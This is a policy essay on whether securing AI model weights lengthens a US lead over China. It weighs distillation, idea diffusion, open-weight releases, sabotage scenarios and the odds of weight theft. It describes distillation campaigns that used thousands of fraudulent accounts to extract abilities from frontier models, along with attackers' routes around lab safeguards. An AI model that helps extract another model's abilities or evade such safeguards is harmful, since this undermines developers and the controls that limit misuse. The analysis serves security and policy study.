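Soviet engineers found ways to defeat SDI that cost much less than copying it, which may be why Soviet leaders grew calmer about it. A country that cannot steal a leading lab's weights also has alternatives. Its companies can train their models on the answers the leader's models give to the public, pick up the leader's ideas from papers and former employees, or do their own research with their own chips. They can give their models away to take customers from the leader. Its government can also try to sabotage the leader's data centers.

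### Learning from the answers

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs* explains that the term once meant, more narrowly, training a "student" model to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model assigns to its possible outputs. Someone who had stolen the weights could see all those probabilities, while a customer usually sees only text.

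A student model can still learn a good deal from the text. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results for students of R1, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 percent, a student with 32 billion weights scored 62.1 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8 percent.

In February 2026 the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese developers of distilling their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* says that OpenAI made similar accusations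 against DeepSeek to a congressional committee, and that Google reported attempts to extract the abilities of its Gemini model.

Anthropic later attributed another 28.8 million exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, cautions that these counts are the companies' own allegations, which nobody has independently verified.

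### How much did distillation help?

Anthropic said that the Chinese labs' rapid advances depended "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI went further in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which named six companies and called distillation the core of their strategy. In a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite*, an American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. But two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

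The technical case for doubt is based on how developers now train their models. A model learns first from an enormous amount of text, then from worked examples, and then through a form of reinforcement learning, in which it practices on problems whose answers a computer can check and learns from its own attempts. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that distilled answers help mainly with the worked examples, and matter less as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher.

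*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), an essay by a researcher at Zyphra, an AI developer that itself uses distillation, reaches a similar conclusion. American labs pay human experts to write worked examples, and Chinese labs could do the same at greater cost. They might not need the examples, since DeepSeek has trained a version of R1 without any. That version worked, though it was less efficient and behaved a little strangely.

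Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a lab match a given level of ability with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. If distillation cut the requirement to a quarter, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have only two-fifths of what it needed to keep up. The White House conceded in an April 2026 memorandum, quoted by Asia Times, that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

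The number of exchanges doesn't show how much distillation helped, because a model may learn a lot or almost nothing from a million answers. A Chinese lab could find out by training the same model with and without the distilled answers, but outsiders cannot run that test. Most of the people making claims also have a stake in the answer. Anthropic supports controls on chip exports to China and used the campaigns to argue that the controls work, while Chinese developers want their own engineering to get the credit. Epoch's estimate of a severalfold saving seems the most reasonable, though it rests on little evidence and Epoch calls it a weak guess.

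Losing access to American models would hurt some Chinese labs more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent labs depend on distillation most, because labs inside large technology companies can use data from their parent companies' other businesses. It cited as evidence that Anthropic had not accused any of the large companies of distillation, but the accusation against Alibaba has since weakened that evidence.

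Weight security doesn't stop distillation. A lab could make its weights impossible to steal and still sell answers to millions of customers, and a rival among them could train its own model on those answers. To prevent that, the lab has to restrict who can use the model, which costs it sales. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes an extreme case from June 2026, when the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreigner. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

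Distillation is also least useful in the situation a rival would fear most, where a lab keeps its best model to itself and uses it to do AI research. Rivals would then have none of that model's answers to learn from.

### Papers, people and proof that something works

Ideas also leave labs through publications, conversations and employees who change jobs. Sometimes a rival needs only to know that something is possible. OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI notes that several other developers followed within months, some using several times less computing power. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

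The rival still has to turn the idea into a working model. Even a lab that understood a new method the day it was released might need three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving its own models. MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, use much more computing power for experiments than for final training runs, so they evidently still have to do most of the research work even when they borrow ideas.

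Ideas and people move in both directions between American and Chinese labs. American labs read Chinese papers, and they tend to win the competition for staff. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, adjusted for the cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

Encrypting the weights does not stop any of this, but other parts of a security program might. A lab worried about spies may publish less, tell each employee less and hire fewer foreigners. These measures would slow the spread of ideas, but they could also backfire. Hendrycks thought real security against China would require American labs to dismiss their Chinese researchers. If they did, some of those researchers would probably take what they know to Chinese labs.

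### Training without the leader's help

Only a rival that develops its own algorithms and has enough chips has a real chance of overtaking the leader. DeepSeek showed that a lab can build a strong model with less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with roughly a tenth of what OpenAI used for o1, though the figure for o1 is speculative.

But the leaders also look for more efficient methods, and they have more computing power to test them. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. Epoch AI doubts that the gap between the two countries' models will narrow much in the next two or three years, but is less sure about later years, when China may be making better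 chips.

This route is expensive and slow. Weight security has no effect on it, but American export controls on chips do, and NDTV reported in November 2026 that Washington planned to tighten them again. A Chinese official worried about catching up would therefore probably care more about the chip controls than about security at American labs. The same official might also consider the two together, as Soviet planners had reason to count American interceptors together with American missiles. Guarded weights are more worrying to a country that also cannot get the chips to train its own models.

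### Giving models away

A rival can publish its model's weights for anyone to download. This takes customers from the leader, though it does not improve the rival's own model. Developers of closed models spend billions on training and hope to recover the money by selling access, which will be harder if a nearly equal model is free. Just Security argues that Chinese labs that distill American models and publish the results are in effect subsidizing the world's AI users at the expense of American developers.

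Open-weight models can also win influence abroad, because no foreign government can switch off a copy that a user has already downloaded. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend them to smaller countries as insurance against losing access to American models, which happened in June 2026. The following month, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model. Around the same time, according to Lambert, Xi Jinping gave a speech that committed China to openness as a strategy. American developers use Chinese models too. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, reports that the American lab Thinking Machines used answers from an earlier Kimi model in training its own.

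Kimi K3 was worse than the leading closed models, at least at hacking. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests by British and American government institutes on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven. On a set of 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best closed models did so for about 20. The institutes had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have had access to the same abilities.

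A rival that publishes a model gives up sales and lets the leader, like anyone else, study the model. This may be why Alibaba has recently leaned toward keeping more of its models closed. Publication can also help criminals and terrorists. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and nobody can recall a published model. Securing the leader's weights doesn't change any of this, unless it makes customers more interested in a model they can hold themselves.

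### How long would sabotage delay the leader?

MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage. A published simulation estimates how much the most violent form, destroying computing hardware, would delay superintelligence in the United States and China. It starts from a forecast of both countries' computing power, in which China's share of the world total falls from about 14 percent to 9 percent by the time of the attack. It also estimates how fast better algorithms will reduce the computing power a model needs. It then removes some of the hardware and calculates the delay for each country.

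| Target | Effect in the simulation |
|---|---|
| 50 to 90 percent of existing computing power | Very little delay |
| Chip factories | At best, a delay nearly ten times as long, but little effect late in the project |
| Both | A similar maximum delay, but one that shrinks less as the project advances |
| Both, plus 90 percent of new computing power each month | The longest delay |

Bombing data centers alone achieves little because countries are adding chips so quickly. Suppose a country has 100 units of computing power and its stock doubles each year. An attack destroys 90 units, leaving 10. If construction continues on schedule, the country adds 100 units over the next year and ends it with 110 instead of 200, which puts it about ten months behind. A year later it has 310 units instead of 400, and is only four or five months behind.

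Destroying chip factories does more harm because most of the chips a country will ever use have not been made yet. But attacking factories works best early, when a government has the least evidence that a rival is close to anything dangerous. By the time the evidence is strong, the rival has installed most of the chips it needs.

The simulation's author suggests treating such attacks as a delay of roughly one to five years. If the attack came in the last year before superintelligence, none of the scenarios produced a delay of more than three years. The defender can shorten the delay by taking over the surviving chips and giving most of them to its leading lab. In the simulation, this nearly canceled the effect of attacking both data centers and factories. After a weaker attack, the leading lab could end up with more computing power than it would otherwise have.

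These results depend on the defender continuing to build on schedule whatever the cost. The delay would be longer if investors refused to pay for data centers that might be bombed and the government did not step in. It would also be longer if AI were less useful for improving algorithms than assumed, because the defender would then need more chips to make up its losses. The simulation does not cover hacking, or attacks on researchers or power supplies.

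China would find such a campaign harder than the United States would. It would have to destroy more targets, and its armed forces are less able to strike at long range. Attacking the factories that supply American companies would also cut off the advanced chips that China imports or smuggles. Either country would have to hit several dozen sites belonging to a nuclear power, and would gain a few years at most.

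Weight security hinders only sabotage by hacking, which is the kind least likely to start a war. A government determined to delay the lab might then be left with only more violent means.

### Which counters make the relationship calmer?

| Counter | What the rival gains | Does weight security hinder it? | Likely effect on the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent training | Its own models and a chance to overtake | No | Calmer, if it has enough chips |
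| Papers and hiring | New ideas, after some delay | Only if the lab also restricts its staff and publications | Mostly calmer |
| Open-weight release | Users and influence | No | More commercial rivalry, and some danger from third parties |
| Distillation | Cheaper progress, but from behind | No, though restricting customers does | Less fear of falling behind, but more disputes |
| Sabotage | Perhaps a few years' delay | It hinders hacking but not missiles | Much more dangerous |

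Distillation is the hardest of these options to classify. A secure lab is less frightening to a rival that can still learn from its products, but American officials treat distillation as close to theft. Just Security proposes sanctions in response and admits that China might retaliate by restricting critical mineral exports. After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry defended distillation as a neutral technique used around the world. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the ministry also accused Washington of pursuing a monopoly over computing power and promised to respond if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

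So far this is a trade dispute. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials told US officials that they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, according to a US official who spoke to Reuters. They made no firm commitments.

A rival confident that it can train its own models has little reason to attack a secure lab. It has more reason if it has lost access to the leader's chips, products and researchers as well as the weights. Even then, China might decide that a delay of a few years was not worth a war, and try to negotiate or accept second place instead.

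The Soviet countermeasures to SDI were reassuring partly because the Soviet Union's goal was fixed. It needed to be able to retaliate after a first strike, and once it could, further American progress mattered only if it took that ability away. Better decoys and faster-burning missiles might have worked for many years, and the United States could not have used them to improve its shield.

A company trying to keep up with the best AI models has to start again with each new one. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who had distilled o1 warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. The leader can also withdraw its products and copy whatever its rivals publish. So none of the peaceful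 counters gives a rival the lasting confidence that Soviet leaders seem to have found by 1987.

But a government may not need the best model. If China mainly wants to be safe from coercion, its goal is closer to the Soviet one. It needs its nuclear forces to survive and its networks to keep working, even against a country with better AI. Woodward and Rogoyski note that AI-assisted hacking has so far relied on familiar weaknesses, such as default passwords and unpatched software. China can fix many of these without matching the leader's models. We don't know whether that would be enough against much more capable AI, and Chinese planners may worry more about future systems than about the ones they can study now, as Wu Riqiang did with the THAAD radar.

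## How much does securing weights lengthen a frontier lead?

A rival that cannot steal a model can still match it by other means, but that takes longer. Securing the weights extends the lead only if the rival would otherwise have stolen them, and only by the time the theft would have saved.

### A simple model

Suppose a leading developer has just finished a model. Let G be the number of months a rival would need to match it without theft, by any mixture of distillation, borrowed ideas and its own research. Let t be the months before the rival could run a stolen copy, and p the chance that it steals one. The leader is ahead by t months if the theft succeeds and by G months if it doesn't, so its expected lead is

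pt + (1 − p)G

If better security cuts the chance of theft from p to q, the expected lead grows by

(p − q)(G − t)

The table assumes that the rival could run a stolen copy after one month and that security cuts the chance of theft from 60 percent to 10 percent. These inputs are illustrative, not measured.

| Months to match without theft (G) | Expected lead, 60 percent chance of theft | Expected lead, 10 percent chance of theft | Months gained |
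|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| 12 | 5.4 | 10.9 | 5.5 |

Securing weights adds little to a lead over a rival that is close behind, because that rival would soon have had an equal model anyway. It also adds less if a stolen copy is hard to use. With G at 4 months, the added lead falls from 1.5 months to 0.5 months if the thief needs 3 months to get the copy running.

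With G at 12 months, the averages of 5.4 and 10.9 months each combine two possible leads, 1 month and 12 months. Better security raises the chance of the 12-month lead from 40 percent to 90 percent but does not make it longer. A cautious planner on the rival's side should therefore have been preparing for a 12-month lead even before security improved.

The formula also covers only one model, and new ones come out quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 the following April, with two other models in between. A rival that wants to stay a month behind through three successive models has to steal all three. If the attempts are independent and each has a 60 percent chance of success, the rival has a 22 percent chance of stealing all three. If each has a 10 percent chance, that falls to 0.1 percent. But the attempts may not be independent, because a spy with lasting access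 to a lab's network might take every model the lab makes.

Cutting the chance of theft by a major power to 10 percent would be hard. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. They write that AI labs face state threats that no company can handle alone, and their experts ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage as the most important priority. Some of the contributors work for a company that sells security testing to labs, so they have an interest in the answer. Still, a lab that relied only on its own measures would probably gain less than the table shows.

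### The measured lags

The gain depends heavily on G, and several organizations have measured something that resembles it. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For every day from January to late May 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. It rises to six if the open model's score must exceed the closed model's. An earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

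Governments have also measured the gap between open-weight and closed models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that model's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In April CAISI had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier.

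The lag is no shorter in the most recent estimates. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3, then the strongest open-weight model at hacking, trailed closed models by six to seven months.

| Measured by | What it compared | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models overall, since 2023 | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | 8 |
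| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, overall | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese models, hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 |

One October report seems to contradict these findings, but it measures the gap in benchmark scores, not months. According to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence found that the best Chinese model trailed by only 3 percent on benchmark scores, down from about 9 percent in May. The scores were 81.1 against 83.4 on a test called LiveBench, and converting that gap into months would require knowing how quickly scores on the test rise.

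### Why none of these is G

The measured lags show how long ago the leader had a model as good as the rival's newest one, whereas G is how long the rival will need to match the leader's newest one. For example, yaroslavvb (2026) reports in *How far behind is open-source AI?* that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one widely used index, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model already scored 60 by the time GLM-5.2 came out.

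The two kinds of gap can differ a lot. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated that Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind when Moonshot AI announced it in July. The same author projected that Moonshot AI would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had launched in April, about 8.6 months after that launch, and that China as a whole would take 11 months on its current trend. These projections forecast the right quantity, although they extend straight lines through a small number of models and use an estimated score for Mythos Preview.

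Release dates are also a poor guide to when a lab had a model. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before its launch. Chinese labs seem to release their models sooner after finishing them, so ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the American lead.

Public tests may also make the follower look closer than it is, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 are consistent with this. The model scored 75 percent on a well-known public programming test, compared with 90 percent for Mythos Preview, but 42 percent compared with 80 percent on a private test that CAISI wrote.

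Finally, the lags already include the effects of any copying. If a Chinese lab has secretly used stolen weights, it would have fallen further behind without them, so G is longer than the measured lag. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States at all. The estimate relies mainly on work by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The leading American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, and past trends suggest that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The think tank estimated that distillation closes about half of that gap.

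But 13 months is too long for G while rivals can still distill the leader's models and borrow its ideas. The estimate is also uncertain, since there is little direct evidence on distillation. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* argues that cutting Chinese labs off from American models would not slow them substantially. If so, the 13-month estimate is itself too high.

I put G between 7 and 13 months, probably nearer the bottom of that range for now. With the other inputs unchanged, security would then add 3 to 6 months. G could also rise for reasons unrelated to weight security. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap might reach nine months as Washington tightened its controls on chips and distillation. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic believes its new safeguards have cut the data distillers can collect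 by 90 to 99 percent, though Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them.

### What a thief still lacks

A thief needs chips to run a stolen model, and their combined memory normally has to hold all of its weights. Woodward and Rogoyski say Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up one byte, as in the compressed version of GLM-5.2 that CAISI tested, they fill 2,800 gigabytes. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented Nvidia chips that included the H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory. Twenty H200s could just hold Kimi K3, and three standard servers with eight chips each would leave some memory for running it. Mythos is rumored to have 10 trillion weights, which at one byte each would take about 71 H200s to hold.

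Any large company could get 24 chips, which would be enough for some purposes. An intelligence agency that stole a model to use for hacking could do a lot of damage with a few servers. One long attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 at the simulated company network cost about $85, and AISI estimated that the same task would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Other uses need far more chips. A government that wanted 100,000 copies of a stolen model to do research around the clock would need 48,000 chips, if each set of 24 could run 50 copies at once. China has that many, but its labs already need them to train models and serve their own customers. A thief in any third country would be even worse off, because the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power used for the most advanced systems.

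The weights also do not contain the methods that produced them. A thief who steals only the weights can run the model and train it further, but does not get the original data, the practice problems or the records of failed experiments. ChinaTalk notes that leading labs pay a premium for the newest data and practice problems, which suppliers often sell more widely and cheaply some months later. A rival with only the weights has to wait for these or make its own before it can build the next model, and the leader may release its own next model within weeks.

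The right value of t depends on how the rival would use the model. For hacking, one month may be about right. For large-scale research, a rival with too few chips might never get the full benefit of the stolen copy, in which case the formula overstates how much security lengthens the lead.

### Models kept inside the lab

Weight security matters much more when a developer keeps its best model to itself, because rivals then have no answers to distill. Suppose a rival needs seven months after a model's release to match it and can make little progress before the release. If the lab first uses the model internally for six months, G is 13 months, counted from the day the lab finished the model. A thief could still have the model running in one month. With the same chances of theft as before, security now adds 6 months to the expected lead instead of 3.

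ChinaTalk makes a similar argument about laws that might delay releases for safety testing. If American labs held back every new model for six more months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The true gap might stay the same or widen, but the public gap would shrink because the released American models would be older. Scaling01 suspects that this explains part of Kimi K3's apparent success, since American labs were already holding back their strongest models.

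In this situation, a rival that relied on public tests would wrongly think it was catching up, and strong security would make the mistake harder to correct.

### Do leads grow by themselves?

A short lead would also matter more if the leader could use its better model to build the next one faster. Suppose this makes its lead, measured as the time its rival would need to catch up at the rival's own pace, grow by 10 percent a month. The expected leads in the first row of the table are 2.2 months without the added security and 3.7 with it. After a year, they would grow to 6.9 and 11.6 months, so the month and a half that security added would become almost five months. The 10 percent is made up, and the more important uncertainty is whether the lead would grow this way at all.

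Some evidence from 2026 suggests that there could be. Scaling01 reports that the length of programming tasks models can complete with 50% reliability, measured by how long a person would take, doubles about every four months, and AI research is largely programming. Models have also become good at writing the low-level code that makes experiments run faster on a chip, which saves researchers time and money. Two models released in April 2026 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has recorded.

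On scaling01's figures, Anthropic's scores on Epoch's index have trended upward by 25 points a year, compared with 14 for both OpenAI and Moonshot AI. If those trends continued, Anthropic would pull 11 points further ahead of Moonshot each year, more than the 8-point gap that Epoch AI found between open and closed models. But Anthropic's trend depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview, and falls to 18 points a year without it. OpenAI presumably also uses its own models for research, and its scores have risen no faster than those of the Chinese labs.

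The best scores on the index have risen somewhat faster. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.3 in April 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.2 that December, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in April 2026. The rate of increase therefore rose from about 11 points a year to about 14. The margin of error on the last score alone is more than 11 points wide, so the change could be noise. Extra computing power could also explain it, without any contribution from AI systems doing AI research.

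The gap between the United States and China has stayed between 4 and 14 months since 2023, and it narrowed on AISI's hacking tests. If leads were already compounding, the gap should be widening. This is only weak evidence against compounding, because a lead that grew inside a lab would not show up in the scores of published models.

Leads may also compound slowly because a rival's own models can speed up its research too. ChinaTalk thinks China is closest to the United States in programming, and Kimi K3 matched Anthropic's best public model at writing the low-level code that speeds up experiments. A leader gains an edge in research only by having better tools than its rival and more chips to run them on. The chips currently look like the bigger advantage, and a rival can't get them by stealing weights.

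The evidence therefore shows that AI helps with AI research, but not that a lead of a few months has begun to grow on its own. That could change with little public warning.

### When is a lead long enough to use?

Even a lead of a few months is valuable for some purposes. A company can win customers with a better model, and a government can hope to influence the rules that other countries adopt. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead so that authoritarian governments do not shape the norms for AI, and that the United States should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts". A Chinese official would have reason to dislike such a lead even if they did not see it as a military threat.

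Hacking is the military use a leader could adopt soonest, because it needs no factories. Woodward and Rogoyski note that, by Anthropic's account, Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and web browser. A government that had such a model to itself for seven months could collect flaws in a rival's networks and exploit them before the rival found them. AISI sees the same months as time for defenders to prepare, since whoever has the best model can also use it to fix software. The rival would not have that model, but it could install patches that others published and disconnect its most important systems.

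Disarming a nuclear power would take much more than a better model. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The improvement in military power has to be very sudden, because rivals can keep pace with a gradual one through their own projects, and it has to undermine the rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A model might help the United States design sensors and interceptors that would undermine China's ability to retaliate, but the United States would still have to build, test and deploy them, and the second stage of Golden Dome is not due until 2035. American leaders would also have to trust an untried system, and China could use the years of construction to protect its missiles.

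At the present pace of progress, a secured lead of 7 to 13 months is long enough for commerce, diplomacy and perhaps a campaign of hacking, but much too short to build the forces for a first strike. If building them took three years, the leader would need a three-year lead, which security alone cannot provide when the rival needs only a year to catch up.

Compounding could produce a three-year lead. If leads grew by 10 percent a month, a lead of 3.7 months would pass three years after about two years, and a lead of 2.2 months would do so about five months later. Securing weights would then bring the danger forward, but the rival's main problem would be how fast the leader's research was accelerating. The rival would have to fear that acceleration even if the leader's security were poor, unless the rival could keep stealing each new model and had enough chips to use them.

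## Is partial protection of model weights destabilizing?

An imperfect missile shield is most dangerous when it only has to stop a retaliation already weakened by a first strike. Security for model weights is also imperfect, so a lab might create the same problem if its protection alarms a rival but can't keep that rival out. Whether it does depends on which attackers the lab can stop and how often they try.

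### The five levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) provides the usual scale for the security of model weights, with five levels defined by the strongest attacker each should withstand. RAND's researchers interviewed more than 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. They listed 38 methods that could help an attacker steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and seizing the building with troops, and estimated how feasible each was for different attackers.

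| Level | Strongest attacker it should withstand | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of security |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside reviews | None specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard | 2 |
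| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on an isolated network, supervised access for everyone | 8 |

The gap between the top two levels, SL4 and SL5, is large. The most capable states can carry out more than 100 routine operations a year, and an SL4 lab should stop most of them. Those states give top priority to only a handful of operations, and RAND claimed only that an SL5 system "could plausibly" stop most of that handful. In 2024, RAND said no lab could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

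The experts mostly agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined major power. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which labs and government partners helped to write, now gives detailed requirements for the top level, some of which depart considerably from current practice.

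### What the labs have reached

In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading labs were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants American labs to be able to adopt SL5 within three years. A year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies at roughly SL3. It reported that Anthropic had adopted some measures closer to SL4, such as letting only approved programs run, but found less public detail about OpenAI.

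*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that Anthropic claims protection against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against sophisticated insiders or states that string together previously unknown software flaws. The company believes no other frontier developer can stop such states either. Anthropic lists ten security measures but has blacked out caveats on six of them, so outsiders can't tell how well those six work.

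In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. The contractors never reached the weights, so Anthropic could end their access by disabling the key, which it did within 90 minutes of finding out. Anthropic could not have cut off someone who had copied the weights.

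Anthropic has published a goal of broadly hardening its systems by July 2027, but says it cannot promise a particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had prototyped doing its main work under extreme security, though without matching physical protection, and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

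### One theft is enough

Suppose a shield stops 95 percent of 50 incoming warheads. On average two or three get through, which is a catastrophe, but a much smaller one than 50. Now suppose that a lab faces 50 attempts to steal its weights and has a 95 percent chance of stopping each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops them all is

0.95^50 ≈ 0.08

so it has a 92 percent chance of losing its weights at least once. The shield also has a 92 percent chance of letting at least one warhead through. But each warhead does its own damage, whereas the first stolen copy gives the thief the whole model and 49 more would add nothing.

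A lab that stopped 99.9 percent of attempts would still have about a 5 percent chance of losing its weights over 50 attempts. The earlier example of a frontier lead assumed that security cut the chance of theft from 60 percent to 10 percent. To achieve that against 50 attempts, the lab would have to cut the thief's success rate from 1.8 percent per attempt to 0.2 percent. AI could make this harder by making attempts cheaper and therefore more numerous. Over 500 attempts, the lab that stops 99.9 percent would have a 39 percent chance of losing its weights.

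Even mediocre security can delay a theft. If the 50 attempts are spread evenly over a year and each has a 5 percent chance of success, a thief will need 20 attempts on average, which would take almost five months. A rival that could match the model on its own in seven months would then save only about two months by stealing it, though it might also find a newer model.

Fifty attempts may also be too high an estimate for the most dangerous attackers, since RAND says that even the most advanced states rarely mount operations of the highest grade. Three attempts, each with a 5 percent chance of success, would give a 14 percent chance of theft.

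### Why real attempts are not independent

All 50 attempts might depend on the same weakness. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the lab's software has a flaw the attacker knows how to use, and that every attempt succeeds if the flaw exists and fails otherwise. Each attempt still has a 5 percent chance of success, but the chance of at least one theft is also 5 percent, rather than the 92 percent it would be if the attempts were independent. However, a lab with the flaw would keep losing models until it found it. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most skilled groups go undiscovered for years.

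Attackers also learn from failure. Gekker and colleagues write that states share tools and coordinate their campaigns, while defenders often work alone. The advisory on distillation from the NSA, CISA and FBI describes Chinese companies whose systems automatically switch to another route when an American lab blocks one. Distillers are not stealing weights, but a thief who adapted this way would have a better chance with each attempt. The lab can learn too, because a failed attempt may reveal the flaw it exploited, and once the lab fixes that flaw, no other thief can use it.

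Attempts to steal weights by different methods are closer to independent than attempts by the same method. RAND sorts its 38 attack methods into nine categories and warns that strong protection against one category does not make up for gaps in another. If the categories were fully independent, a lab with a 95 percent chance of resisting the attacks in each one would have only a 63 percent chance of resisting the attacks in all nine.

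Security layers help the defender because a thief has to get past every one. If each layer stopped half of all attempts independently of the others, two layers (SL3) would let through 25 percent, four (SL4) about 6 percent, and eight (SL5) about 0.4 percent. A trusted employee might get past several layers at once, which is one reason RAND's experts worried so much about insiders.

A model's size also makes it harder to steal. Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that almost nobody needs direct access to the weights, so a lab can limit how fast data leaves the building without stopping people from using the model. Ten trillion weights at one byte each take up 10,000 gigabytes. A thief who could smuggle out 100 gigabytes a day would need 100 days, and the lab might notice in time. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be very useful, while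 others thought they would fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

### Keeping out criminals but not major states

The leading labs have roughly this level of security now. It leaves China's access largely intact, so it gives China little reason for alarm. Hendrycks and colleagues want labs to be about this secure.

Partial protection could still cause trouble if the leader overrates it. American officials might believe that their labs are a year ahead when China has secretly copied the best model. They might then press harder in a dispute, as a country with good missile defense does in Powell's model, while Chinese officials would see no need to give way. Theft can calm a rivalry only if the leader knows about it, and the thief has good reason to hide it.

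### Keeping out most states

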